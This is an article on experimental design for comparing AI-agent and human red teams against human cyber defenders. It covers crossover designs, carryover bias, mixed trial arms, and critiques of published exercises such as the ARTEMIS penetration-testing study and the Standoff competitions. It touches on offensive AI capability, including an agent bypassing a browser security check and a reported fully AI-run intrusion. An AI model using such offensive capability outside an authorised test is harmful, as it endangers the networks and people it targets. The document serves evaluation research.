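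The case for asking defenders which type of attacker they think they faced is stronger in tests of AI attackers, because testers know very little about what defenders notice and asking takes almost no effort. Testers can learn from the answers whether their precautions worked and what to fix, but not how much recognition changed the result. Lensen and colleagues found that many women recognised the procedure, but saw no effect on how often the couples tried to conceive or broke the trial's rules. A defending team might likewise recognise an AI agent and behave no differently. To find out whether recognition affects the results, testers have to vary what they tell the teams and compare the outcomes. Lensen and colleagues cite medical trials that did this by blinding a randomly chosen part of their participants, and treatments looked more effective among those who knew what they were getting.

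## Crossover and counterbalanced designs

Blinding can hide what kind of attacker a session contains, but defenders still remember earlier sessions. When the same teams return, the usual way to stop memory from distorting the comparison between attackers is a crossover design, in which each team faces every type of attacker in random order. According to *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024), farm researchers used the idea as early as the 1840s. Most of what we know about its strengths and faults comes from medicine and software engineering, because there seems to be no published crossover trial of AI and human attackers against live defenders.

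### The two-period design

In the simplest counterbalanced crossover design, half the teams face the AI attacker first and a human red team second, and the other half face them in reverse. If every team faced the AI first, the defenders would be more practised by the time they faced the human red team, which would look easier to stop than it is. Using both orders means each attacker faces practised defenders equally often.

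Suppose testers measure the minutes a team needs to contain the intruder. The usual model treats each result as a sum of separate effects:

minutes = team + period + attacker + carryover + chance

The team effect is how slow or fast that team generally is. The period effect, p₁ or p₂, depends only on whether the session comes first or second, so it includes general practice. The attacker effect is a_AI or a_H. Carryover appears only in the second session, and it is the extra change that comes from having met a particular attacker first. Call it c_AI after the AI and c_H after the human. Leaving out the team effect and chance, the expected results are:

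| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | p₁ + a_AI | p₂ + a_H + c_AI |
| Human first | p₁ + a_H | p₂ + a_AI + c_H |

For each team, testers subtract the second result from the first. A slow team is slow in both sessions, so its team effect disappears. On average the differences are:

AI first: (p₁ − p₂) + (a_AI − a_H) − c_AI

Human first: (p₁ − p₂) − (a_AI − a_H) − c_H

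Subtracting the second line from the first removes the period effects and leaves twice the gap between the attackers, so testers divide by two:

estimate = (a_AI − a_H) − (c_AI − c_H) / 2

The estimate is off by minus half the difference between the two carryovers. If both attackers leave the same carryover, the error is zero, because a lesson that helps defenders equally after either attacker has the same effect as general practice. When the carryovers differ, neither randomizing the order nor adding more teams removes the error.

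### A worked example

Suppose that teams with no earlier sessions need 100 minutes to contain the AI and 80 to contain the human, so the true gap is 20 minutes. Practice saves 10 minutes in the second session. Facing the AI first saves another 5 minutes against the human, and facing the human first saves another 25 against the AI. Perhaps the second saving is larger because the human red team hides so well that defenders learn to search the logs thoroughly, which then works very well against the AI.

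| Group | First session | Second session | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 100 (AI) | 65 (human) | 35 |
| Human first | 80 (human) | 65 (AI) | 15 |

The crossover estimate is (35 − 15) / 2 = 10 minutes, half the true gap of 20 minutes. The formula gives the same 10-minute shortfall, since the carryovers of −5 and −25 minutes differ by 20 and half of that is 10.

Either group's results alone would mislead testers more than the average of the two. The AI-first teams took 35 minutes longer against the AI than against the human, because all their practice came before they faced the human. The human-first teams contained the AI 15 minutes faster than the human. Averaging over the two orders removes the error due to practice, but not the error due to unequal carryover.

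Drug trials have the same problem when only one treatment's effect lasts into the next period. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes a placebo that seems to work because patients still have some of the active drug in their bodies from the first period. Similarly, the AI attacker in the example looks weaker because the defenders had already learned from the human red team.

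Differences in scale can cause a similar error. If practice cuts every containment time by 10% instead of by 10 minutes, it saves more time against the AI, which takes longer to contain, than against the human, so the period effect differs between the two attackers. Testers can often fix this by analysing the logarithms of the times, because equal percentage changes become equal differences in the logarithms.

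### What the design saves

Testers accept this risk because a crossover needs far fewer teams. With 2n teams, n in each order, the variance of the crossover estimate (the square of its typical chance error) is σ²(1 − ρ) / n, where σ² is the variance of results between teams in a single session and ρ is the correlation between a team's two results. If n of those teams faced only the AI and the other n only the human, the variance would be 2σ² / n.

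The ratio of the crossover's variance to that of the parallel-group design is (1 − ρ) / 2, so at ρ = 0.6 the crossover has a fifth of the variance. It gains a factor of two because every team supplies a result against each attacker, and the remaining factor of 2.5 because each team serves as its own comparison.

How much a crossover design gains depends on the correlation ρ, which testers rarely know in advance. In *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021) calculated ρ for 35 crossover experiments in software engineering, where people did a task such as finding faults with two different techniques. It averaged only 0.2 to 0.3. They had expected a higher value, because software managers generally believe that some engineers are consistently much better than others.

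Kitchenham and colleagues quote the standard figure that separate groups need 128 participants in total for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The last column below starts from that figure.

| Correlation ρ | Variance compared with separate groups | Participants needed instead of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64 |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 48 |
| 0.6 | 20% | about 26 |

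Even when a participant's results in the two conditions are uncorrelated, a crossover design needs half as many people as a parallel-group design. It saves fewer sessions than people, because 64 participants with two sessions each still take 128 sessions.

Kitchenham and colleagues suggest that short training or toy tasks may have kept the correlations low, so experiments with longer training might show higher ones. Most of the data also came from experiments that members of their own group had run. Defending teams could be more consistent than these participants, since some of Prebot and colleagues' players defended well throughout. A small pilot won't settle whether they are, because in simulations with a true correlation of 0.25, samples of five people produced a negative correlation 32% of the time.

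### When a biased estimate is closer to the truth

A biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one if it varies less. Suppose the times in the worked example have a standard deviation of 30 minutes between teams and ρ is 0.6. The crossover estimate has a bias of 10 minutes, whatever the number of teams. The typical error below combines that bias with random variation.

| Teams | Typical error, crossover | Typical error, separate groups |
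|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.7 minutes | 13.4 minutes |
| 60 | 10.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

With fewer than about 29 teams, the crossover does better than separate groups despite its bias. With more teams, separate groups do better because their error keeps shrinking, while the crossover's error can't fall below 10 minutes.

Carryover is also more likely to give testers false confidence in a large crossover, so those with many teams have the most reason to worry about it. With 60 teams, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 17 minutes and miss the true gap of 20 minutes. With 20 teams, it would run from about −2 to 22 minutes, which is imprecise but includes the true gap.

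### Why waiting doesn't remove knowledge

Medical researchers often put a washout period between two treatments, long enough for the first drug to leave the body. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) explains that crossover designs suit treatments whose effect ends when they stop, and outcomes that aren't permanent. Repeated sessions on a cyber range meet the condition on outcomes, because testers can reset the network, but not the condition on effects, because defenders remember what they learned in earlier sessions.

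Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016) argue in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* that programmers can't unlearn a technique on request. They may forget parts of it, but nobody knows how long that takes or whether they ever forget it completely. Similarly, a defending team that has seen an intruder target the file server first could easily remember that months later, especially if somebody wrote it down.

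Waiting also gives the defenders time to learn more. Vegas and colleagues warn that a gap between periods lets participants study on their own and discuss the task with others. Security staff might read about AI attackers, deal with a real incident or ask another team what it faced. A few days' rest after a 12-hour session does reduce tiredness, which makes the second session fairer. But if the pause is long, more of the difference between sessions will come from events that the testers don't control.

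Carryover can include motivation as well as knowledge. Vegas and colleagues describe an experiment that compared Java and Scala with participants who knew only Java. Those who started with Scala might have got stuck and gone into the second period discouraged. A team that loses to an AI attacker in 20 minutes might likewise put less effort into its next session, or much more. A night's sleep may reduce discouragement more than it reduces knowledge, so the two probably fade at different speeds.

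### Testing for carryover before choosing the analysis

For many years, the standard advice was a two-stage procedure that goes back to Grizzle in 1965. Researchers first test whether the carryovers differ. If the test finds no difference, they use both periods. If it finds one, they discard the second period and compare only the first-period results, which no earlier treatment could have affected.

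The test compares the two groups' totals over both sessions. In the worked example, the AI-first teams total 165 minutes and the human-first teams 145. The 20-minute gap equals the difference between the carryovers, because everything else appears once in each total.

The first problem is that the test is weak, because totals don't cancel out differences between teams the way subtraction does. With 20 teams and the same assumptions as before, the difference between totals has a standard error of 24 minutes, larger than the 20-minute difference the test is meant to detect. Even at the lenient 10% significance level researchers commonly use for this test, it would detect the carryover only about 22% of the time. In the other 78% of trials, testers would go on to use the estimate biased by 10 minutes.

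False alarms from the carryover test also bias the comparison between attackers. As Senn recounts in *Viewpoint*, Peter Freeman published a paper in 1989 that exposed serious flaws in the procedure and led many statisticians to reject it. The main flaw is that the carryover test uses the same first-session results as the fallback analysis, which compares only first sessions. Suppose there is no carryover and no difference between the attackers, but the AI-first group happens to contain the slower teams. Their high total times trigger the carryover test, and their slow first session makes the AI look harder to stop in the fallback analysis. Researchers therefore switch to the first-session comparison in the trials where chance has distorted it most.

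At ρ = 0.6, the correlation between the carryover test and the first-session comparison is 0.89 (the square root of (1 + ρ) / 2). When there is no carryover and no difference between attackers, the carryover test still gives a false positive in 10% of trials. In those trials, the first-session comparison is significant about 40% of the time instead of 5%. Overall, the two-stage procedure has a false positive rate of 8% to 9%, instead of the 5% researchers expect. Adding teams doesn't lower this rate, which depends only on ρ and the chosen significance levels.

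Senn complains that he still encounters the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, a trial of an Alzheimer's drug, planned two carryover tests for each outcome and would have used only the first period if either was significant. Running two tests at the 5% level raises the chance of a false positive to as much as 10%.

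Significant carryover tests are also hard to interpret. Vegas and colleagues cite a review of 324 AB/BA trials in which the test was significant in 37 trials for one outcome and 34 for another. At the 10% level, chance alone would produce about 32. Some statisticians conclude that researchers should leave carryover out of the analysis. This may be sensible for drugs after a long washout, but Vegas and colleagues reject it for software engineering, where researchers know much less about carryover. The same argument applies at least as strongly to defenders, who are supposed to learn from their sessions.

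Adding a carryover term to the model in every trial avoids the two-stage procedure but gives up most of the design's advantage, because in a two-period design with free carryover, only the first session provides information about the attackers. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* reports simulations of this loss of power. When a person's results had a correlation of 0.5 and there was no carryover, a model without the term detected the real effect in 46% of trials, and a model with it did so in 14%, no better than a simple comparison of two groups. With the largest simulated carryover, leaving the term out made the estimate about 26% too low.

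### Groups that meet the same attacker twice

A significant carryover test in a two-period trial can have several causes. Vegas and colleagues point out that the data cannot distinguish carryover from an advantage of one order over the other, or from anything else that changes the gap between treatments from one period to the next. For example, if a fault on the range slowed only the human red team in the second week, the totals for the two orders would differ without any carryover.

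Testers can separate some of these by adding two groups, one that meets the AI twice and one that meets the human twice. Suppose the worked example had such groups, and the second-session times were:

| Met in the first session | Second session against AI | Second session against human |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 65 |
| Human | 65 | 55 |

The difference in containment time between the AI and human attackers depends on which attacker, if any, a team has already met, so no single number describes it. The AI takes 20 minutes longer to contain than the human for teams that have met neither attacker, 10 minutes longer for teams that have already met the human, and 15 minutes less for teams that have already met the AI.

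The usual analysis doesn't allow for this. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) notes that the linear mixed-effects model, a standard extension of the sum of effects above, assumes the same treatment effect in every period and after every history. In simulations with 100 participants, the model's confidence intervals contained the true effect much less often than they should have in two of the scenarios. Testers who expect defenders to learn should report the gap separately for each history, as in the table.

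The extra groups also help with blinding. If the testers tell teams beforehand that some of them will face the same type of attacker twice, a team that recognises its first attacker can't deduce the type of its second.

Using all four orders reduces precision. If 20 teams are split evenly among them, only ten face both attackers and can serve as their own comparison. Testers can instead add a third session, so that a team faces, for example, the AI twice and then the human, but this takes more of each team's time and adds another round of learning.

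### Latin squares and Williams designs

With three or more attackers, there are many possible orders in which teams can face them. A Latin square uses only a few of these orders while still placing each attacker once in every position. For attackers A, B and C, the orders could be ABC, BCA and CAB, with a third of the teams assigned to each, so that practice affects all three attackers equally.

A simple Latin square doesn't balance who follows whom, however. In these three orders B comes directly after A twice and never after C, so B's results contain carryover from A but none from C. Vegas and colleagues call a design balanced for carryover when each treatment follows each of the others equally often. With three attackers, this takes all six possible orders. With four, testers need only four orders, as in this example of what statisticians call a Williams design:

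| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each attacker appears once in every column, and each of the 12 possible pairs, such as A followed by B, appears exactly once.

Balance spreads carryover evenly but doesn't remove it, because no attacker follows itself. When defenders learn a lot from one attacker, all its rivals become easier to stop, but it gets no such disadvantage. If carryover comes only from the previous attacker and is the same whichever attacker comes next, the error in comparing two attackers is the difference between their carryovers divided by the number of attackers. With the carryovers from the worked example, the error would be 10 minutes with two attackers and 5 minutes with four.

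A Williams design was made for drugs that wear off after one period, so it protects much less against the memory of an experienced team, which lasts beyond the next session. If lessons from every earlier attacker last and add up, the error in comparing two attackers stays at half the difference between their carryover effects, however many attackers there are, because each comes before the other in half of the orders. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* also notes that carryover models become more complex with more than two treatments.

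Kitchenham, Madeyski and Brereton (2019), in *Problems with Statistical Practice in Human-Centric Software Engineering Experiments*, advise researchers to compare only two treatments and to balance only the most important other factors. This is good advice for tests with defenders, because each additional attacker requires another session from every team. Testers who need more can use the algorithm by Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha, which constructs designs for any number of factors with two to five levels each and is illustrated with examples from security research.

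### Altered copies of the range

Some of what carries over is knowledge of the network, and testers can remove much of it by changing the network. Software researchers do something similar when engineers have to find faults in a document. Kitchenham and colleagues explain in their paper on statistical practice that engineers given the same document twice might remember the faults, so researchers switch to a different document in the second period.

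An altered copy of a range might have new machine names and addresses, different passwords, and the payroll server in another subnet. With two copies, testers can use four groups:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI on range 1 | Human on range 2 |
| 2 | Human on range 1 | AI on range 2 |
| 3 | AI on range 2 | Human on range 1 |
| 4 | Human on range 2 | AI on range 1 |

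Groups 1 and 2 alone would give each attacker a turn on each range, but range 2 would always come second. If range 2 suited the AI, the effect would look like carryover. Groups 3 and 4 make it possible to distinguish the effect of the range from carryover.

Researchers sometimes can't vary the order in which participants see the test systems. Vegas and colleagues had 22 students test one program with one technique and, a week later, a second program with another. All the students worked on the programs in the same order, so the researchers couldn't separate the difficulty of the second program from the effect of a week's extra practice. They accepted this because students who had worked on different programs in the first week could have told each other about the faults. Defenders from the same company might also talk, and a team that hears where the payroll server is on range 2 gains most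 of the advantage that switching ranges was meant to remove.

The copies also need to be equally difficult. Testers can check part of this cheaply by running the AI attacker many times on each copy with no defenders. If it solves one in 3 hours and the other in 8, they aren't equivalent. This check doesn't show whether the copies are equally hard to defend, which may depend on how many false alerts the simulated employees cause.

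Defenders who move to a new network keep what they learned about the attacker. A team that learned on range 1 that an agent tends to attack the file server first can use that on range 2 if range 2 also has a file server. Using altered copies of a network can also remove too much of the defenders' familiarity with it if the result is meant to apply to staff who know their own network.

### Separate groups that meet one attacker once

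If each team faces only one attacker, once, carryover between attackers can't occur. Testers assign the attacker at random, so the difference between the groups' averages is an unbiased estimate of the first-contact gap, which in the worked example is 100 minutes against 80. This design needs many teams because differences in skill between teams no longer cancel. Matching the precision of a 20-team crossover at ρ = 0.6 would take 100 teams, although the number of sessions would rise only from 40 to 100.

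Testers can recover some of the lost precision with a warm-up session, in which every team defends against the same scripted attacker before it meets its real one. They then adjust each team's result for its warm-up performance. If warm-up and real results have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment cuts the variance by 36% (ρ²). The warm-up also gives every team some general practice. Its script should have as little as possible in common with either real attacker. Testers could also pair teams of similar skill and assign one team from each pair to each attacker, but Vegas and colleagues warn that forming pairs takes a lot of time and that people aren't always comparable.

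The first sessions of a crossover trial form a parallel-group trial, since no team has met any attacker before then. Testers can report this first-session comparison next to the crossover estimate if, before seeing any results, they commit to reporting both. A large disagreement between the two estimates may mean that the carryovers differ, but with few teams it may also be due to chance.

### How researchers have used crossover designs in practice

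Software engineering experiments are a useful guide to what can go wrong, because they also test skilled people who learn as they take part. Vegas and colleagues searched 930 papers published in leading conferences and journals between 2012 and 2014 and found 82 that reported experiments with human participants. The 82 papers covered 124 experiments, and 68 of these, from 39 papers, used a crossover design. Only five of the 39 papers called the design a crossover.

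Vegas and colleagues then checked 38 of the papers against a list of good practices, leaving out one that shared an author with their own paper.

| Good practice | Papers that followed it, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Explain the choice of periods and their possible effects | 1 |
| Explain the choice of orders and their possible effects | 2 |
| Deal with carryover when designing the experiment | 0 |
| Account for repeated results from the same person | 21 |
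| Deal with carryover in the analysis | 0 |
| Include period and order in the analysis | 0 |

Two papers mentioned carryover but confused it with general learning or tiredness. Vegas and colleagues acknowledge that some of the zeros may reflect poor reporting rather than poor design, because a short conference paper may leave out the reasons for a choice. Poor reporting doesn't explain why eleven papers used statistical tests that assume every result comes from a different person.

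The effect of that mistake depends on the data. If 20 teams defend twice, such a test treats the 40 results as coming from 40 teams, which overstates the independent evidence and can produce false positives. It also counts differences in skill between teams as random error, which can hide real effects. At ρ = 0.6, the standard error is about 58% too large, so testers would mostly miss differences that their design could have detected.

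Researchers continued to analyze repeated measurements as if they came from independent groups. Kitchenham and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from leading journals, each reporting a family of related experiments, with 45 experiments and 1,303 participants in all. Twelve of the papers measured people repeatedly, and 8 of those made this mistake.

In *Meta-analysis for families of experiments in software engineering* (Kitchenham, Madeyski and Brereton, 2019), the same researchers also tried to recalculate the combined results of 13 such families, most of which used crossovers. They counted a result as reproduced if their figure was within 0.05 of the published effect size. They reproduced the results of five papers but not those of seven others. The remaining paper's analysis was correct, but its result differed because of rounding. They published revised results for the papers they couldn't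 reproduce.

Guidelines have helped a little. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, examined 67 crossover experiments in 48 papers that cited the guidelines by Vegas and colleagues. Two experiments included carryover in the statistical model, compared with none in the original review. Three had a washout period, which lasted 30 minutes in one case and a day in another. No paper modelled all four of the main threats, which are practice or tiredness, order, differences between people, and carryover. The researchers neither addressed nor mentioned 47% of the threats. Frattini and colleagues think papers that don't cite the guidelines probably do worse.

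## Mixing human and AI red teams in one trial

In a mixed trial, the same defenders face an AI attacker in some sessions and a human red team in others, on the same range. The human sessions give testers a baseline for the AI's results. If the AI attacker reaches its goal in 60% of its sessions, it may be strong or the defenders may be weak. If the human red team succeeds in only 30% of its sessions, a strong AI attacker is the better explanation.

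Mixing also means that defenders have to work out in each session whether they face an AI or a person, because the attacker is chosen at random. A team that faces an AI every time will soon assume the attacker is an AI, however carefully the testers hide the clues.

Finally, mixing gives a defending team less chance to learn any one attacker's habits. A team that faces the same agent in all six sessions has met it five times before the last one. If the sessions are split equally among two agents and a human red team, the defenders meet each attacker only twice. They still get six sessions of general practice, though, and testers get only two results per attacker from each team.

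The human red team also learns, and testers can't reset it. By its tenth session it knows where the payroll server is, while a freshly reset agent has to search for it again. The human team would then seem to improve relative to the AI during the trial, even if the defenders hadn't changed. Testers can reduce this effect by hiring several red teams and giving each only a few sessions. They can also let every red team study the network beforehand and put the same information in the agent's instructions.

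### One attacker per session or several at once

Testers can give each session a single attacker, or let a human red team and an AI agent attack the same network at the same time. Simultaneous attacks use fewer defender hours, and real companies can have two intruders at once, but the results are much harder to interpret.

If the AI scans noisily while the red team works quietly, the defenders may spend the whole session chasing the AI and miss the red team. Or they may cut off an entire subnet because of the AI and throw the red team out by accident. In both cases the red team's result depends on what the AI did, so it doesn't show how the red team would have done alone. The attackers can also affect each other directly, for example if one changes a password the other was using.

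It is also unclear which attacker a defensive action was aimed at. If the defenders cancel a stolen account after 20 minutes, both attackers may have been using it. The attackers' logs show whose access ended, but not which attacker the defenders thought they were stopping. The question of whether the team faced an AI or a person also no longer has a single right answer.

Separate sessions are therefore better for comparing attackers. Testers who also want to know how well defenders cope with two intruders at once can add simultaneous attacks as an extra condition.

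### What each arm shows

A mixed trial can have more arms than human and AI.

| Arm | What the defenders face | What the arm helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | A red team without AI | The baseline for the other attackers |
| AI alone | An agent that nobody helps during the run | How the agent compares with people |
| AI with a human operator | An agent that a person directs or corrects | What the person adds to the agent, and the agent to the person |
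| Replay | The recorded traces of an earlier attack | Differences between defending teams, because the attack is always the same |
| No attack | Only the simulated employees | False alarms and needless countermeasures |

The human arm needs a rule about AI tools, because red teams now use them routinely. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes the final of a US student competition in which seven security professionals attacked networks defended by student teams. One of them, Dan Borges, had AI agents install malware on several dozen machines while he planned his next step. Two others sometimes went out for food while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept attacking. If testers ban such tools, the human arm no longer resembles a modern red team, but allowing them turns it into the arm with an AI and an operator.

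The AI arm needs an agent that can make progress without help. *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) mentions a Russian test in September in which only 33 of 310 agents completed a full training attack. If an agent gets stuck, the defenders win easily and testers learn little about them. Trying out candidate agents without defenders first would avoid wasting sessions. The choice of agent matters a lot, since the strongest models solve even hardened ranges in nearly every run.

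An operator can hide the agent's failures. CNews reports that on Positive Technologies' training range, a supervising expert corrects the agent to keep the exercise going. This suits training, but in a trial each correction removes a failure the agent would have had on its own. Testers should log every intervention and set rules for when the operator may step in. The operator also remembers earlier sessions, even if the agent doesn't.

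Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers reach their goal in 40% of sessions with people alone, 50% with the AI alone, and 65% with the AI and a human operator. A trial with only the first two arms would show the AI doing 10 points better than people. It would not show that people with an AI do 25 points better than people without one, which may matter more to a company whose likely attackers are criminals using AI tools.

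A replay shows every team the same evidence. Standoff Cyberbones, a training simulator from Positive Technologies, loads the logs of past live attacks into the defenders' usual tools. According to CNews' *Год с запуска Standoff Cyberbones* (2025), more than 1,600 people used it in its first year. A trial could replay one recorded human attack and one recorded AI attack for every team, with no red team on duty. The teams could judge which was which and reconstruct what happened.

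However, a recorded attack continues unchanged whatever the defenders do, even if they switch off a machine. Replays can therefore measure how well defenders detect and investigate an attack, but not whether they would have stopped it. Each recording also works only once per team unless the testers change its details, and even then the team may recognise the course of the attack.

Sessions without an attack show what defenders do simply because they expect one. If teams cut off a healthy machine in 60% of these sessions and in 65% of sessions with an AI attacker, most of that disruption comes from the defenders' expectations. Telling teams that some sessions have no attack also makes the trial more like ordinary work, because they can't assume that every odd alert comes from an intruder.

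Few trials can run enough sessions for all five arms. If sessions are independent, a trial needs about 390 per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 40% and 50%, and about 170 per arm for the difference between 50% and 65%. Replays and sessions without an attack take attackers little work, but they use as many defender hours as other sessions of the same length. Testers with few teams will learn more from two or three arms that fit their question than from a few sessions in each of the five.

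### Matching the attackers

If the human red team and the AI have different goals, starting access, tools or time, a trial partly measures those differences. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (ICLR 2026) shows how far matching can go on a real network. The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, recruited ten professional penetration testers to each search a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines, for weaknesses. They also ran six existing AI agents on the same networks, along with their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents.

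The agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals, and nearly all the agents received identical instructions. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only its first ten hours counted. The score was the sum of the difficulty and severity of each confirmed weakness.

One version of ARTEMIS scored 95.2 and beat nine of the ten professionals. Another, built on a different model, scored 53.2 and beat five. The professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. If a trial had used only one of them as its human red team, the second version of ARTEMIS could have appeared far better or far worse than "humans", depending on which professional was chosen. A human arm needs several red teams for the same reason that a trial needs several defending teams.

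Some things didn't match despite the researchers' efforts:

- The best professional had done a lot of scouting from outside before receiving the virtual machine, and so had a head start.
- The professionals could spread their ten hours over four days, while ARTEMIS worked without a break.
- ARTEMIS had nearly three sub-agents working at once on average, and eight at its peak. A person can run several scans at once but has to follow up the results one by one.
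- ARTEMIS works through text commands and struggles with graphical screens. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows computer through a web page for remote control, which ARTEMIS missed unless it received hints.

The last difference sometimes helped the AI. Modern browsers blocked the web page of one old server, and the professionals gave up on it. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in with a command that skipped the browser's security check.

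Testers could give human and AI red teams equal hours on the clock, equal working hours or equal budgets, and the choice can decide the result. In ten hours on the clock, ARTEMIS got far more working time than a person, but at a low price. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for its full 16 hours, while each professional received $2,000.

Rankings in timed contests are sensitive to timing. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes seven contests that Anthropic entered with its model Claude. In one, where teams solved security puzzles, the researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late. It came 30th of 161 teams, and Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. In another, Claude was in 4th place after an hour, but it solved only two more puzzles over the next two days and finished 39th. Testers should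 fix the length of a session before they see how either kind of attacker performs.

Even with the same time and tools as a human red team, an AI agent will still behave differently. Positive Technologies investigated a break-in at a Russian company that it believes AI agents carried out alone. According to Kommersant's *Positive Technologies впервые расследовала кибератаку, полностью реализованную ИИ-агентами*, the intruders went from first entry to stealing confidential data in about three hours and reached more than ten machines. The intruders took some steps that made no sense to the human investigators, and they mixed technically difficult actions with simple errors, such as wrong command syntax, which they quickly corrected.

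A human red team can't match an AI agent's speed and would have to fake its mistakes. Slowing the agent down would change the attacker under test. The measured gap between human and AI attackers therefore reflects all their differences, including speed, parallel work and odd errors, so it can show which is harder to stop but not why.

### What the university's defenders did

The professionals and agents in the ARTEMIS study met almost no resistance, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions. During the agents' runs, one staff member watched the network's logs for problems and a member of the research team followed each agent and could shut it down, but their job was to prevent accidents rather than catch intruders.

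The ranking might have been different if defenders had resisted. An attacker that probes several machines at once probably sets off more alerts than one that works through them in turn, but here alerts had no consequences. The researchers list the lack of active defence among the study's limitations, along with a sample too small for statistical tests. They also propose building copies of the network for future tests. Copies would also help because the owners of a live network repair what one attacker finds, so the next attacker may face a different target. In this study, at least some weaknesses stayed open long enough for most of the professionals to find them.

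### When attackers treat teams differently

Testers also have to make sure that attackers put the same effort into every session, which is easy to get wrong. In February 2025, Claude defended a network against human attackers for eight hours in the qualifying round of a regional contest within the same US student competition. It came 10th of 28 teams, but Anthropic notes that it was "not targeted as aggressively as the human teams."

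Easier treatment would have inflated Claude's ranking. But Anthropic had also given Claude an outdated version of the software it used to run commands, which held it back. Nobody can tell from the final ranking which of the two mattered more. In the regional final that March, Claude came 6th of 9. The student teams also had to protect physical devices such as security cameras, while Claude didn't, because the organisers' setup was too hard to reproduce for it.

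The national final in April 2026 also treated the AI team differently. Anthropic's team of up to 32 agents competed against ten student teams of eight and came seventh. Two of the professionals, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked only the AI team, while the others attacked the students. If the seven people whom The Star described were the whole red team, two attackers faced the AI team and five faced the ten student teams. But Cowen and Anderson left much of the work to Claude Code, so the AI team may have spent part of the contest defending against Anthropic's own technology. It is unclear whether the AI team had a harder or easier time than the students.

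The same could happen with human defenders. A human red team might ease off against struggling defenders out of sympathy, or try harder than usual because it doesn't want to lose to the AI in the other arm. An AI agent with fixed instructions won't have information about the contest. Testers can limit the problem by randomly assigning red teams to defenders, fixing the number of attackers and hours per session, and counting each red team's attack attempts. The counts would show any large differences between sessions.

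### The Standoff exercise of October 2026

An eight-hour online exercise that Positive Technologies ran in October 2026, as part of its Standoff series, came close to a mixed trial. According to CNews' *ИИ в атаке и защите*, which relies on the company's representatives, security teams from government, banking, retail, telecoms and other sectors took part. For the first time in the series, they investigated attacks by AI agents as well as by human hackers, and they had to reconstruct each attack from the point of entry to the goal.

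The organisers scored teams by the damage to an imaginary business. Careful evidence counted most for a data leak, and speed counted most for broken equipment. The team NullSec won because it preserved the most profit. A separate award for "AI detectives" went to the Belarusian cloud provider beCloud, which identified most accurately whether a hacker or an AI agent was behind an attack.

The award shows that the teams had to work out for themselves whether the attacker was human or AI, which is rare in a published exercise. But defenders who can win a prize for spotting the AI will probably pay more attention to odd errors and typing speed than defenders whose only job is to stop the intruder, so even complete results might overstate how often an ordinary team would notice an AI attacker.

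Positive Technologies announced the results on 9 October. Neither CNews nor Antipov, who cites that announcement, gives the figures that a mixed trial would need:

- how many attacks of each type the teams saw, and in what order
- how often each team was right, separately for human and AI attacks
- whether all teams investigated the same attacks
- whether teams did better or worse against the AI agents than against the hackers

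Without the accuracy rates, beCloud's award is weak evidence that defenders can recognise an AI, because a team would have come first even if all of them were guessing. If 15 teams each judged ten attacks by tossing a coin, there would be a 57% chance that at least one team got eight or more right.

beCloud also had more experience with the organiser's material than a typical newcomer. CNews' *beCloud внедрил Standoff Defend для постоянной практики команды своего центра кибербезопасности* (2026) reported in August that its analysts were training on Positive Technologies' range, with mentors from the company, and had competed in earlier Standoff events. Some of the training scenarios came from what attackers had done at those events. beCloud may therefore have learned how Standoff's human hackers work, and recognised the AI agents as the attackers who didn't fit. The two companies are also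 business partners. In November they agreed to launch the range in Belarus, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies и beCloud запустят онлайн-полигон Standoff Defend в Белоруссии* (2026). This doesn't mean that the award was undeserved, but it is a reason to want the numbers behind it.

It is also unclear whether the defenders could have stopped any of the attacks. Antipov writes that the October exercise built on a one-day format that Positive Technologies had launched in the spring. CNews' *Positive Technologies запускает однодневную программу киберучений Standoff для бизнеса* (2026) describes that format as a retrospective analysis of real attacks. If the October teams also investigated recorded attacks, the exercise was closer to a replay arm than a live defence, and would be useful evidence on how well defenders recognise attacks but not on how well they contain them.

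The accounts also don't explain how independently the AI agents worked. Antipov calls them autonomous, but in August the same company had said its agents couldn't work reliably without a person. If an expert corrected them during the attacks, some of the traces the teams examined came from that expert, so asking whether the attacker was a "hacker or AI agent" was not quite fair.

The company's own AI system for investigating incidents, MaxPatrol O2, took part alongside the human teams. The organisers published neither its place nor a comparable score, so readers can't tell how it did against the human teams.

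### Military exercises

NATO's exercises have far more defenders than any of these tests, but they are for training, not for comparing attackers. The alliance's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs the Crossed Swords exercise, which focuses on offensive operations. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reports that the 2026 edition brought in AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak, a programme for widening access to its models' cyber capabilities.

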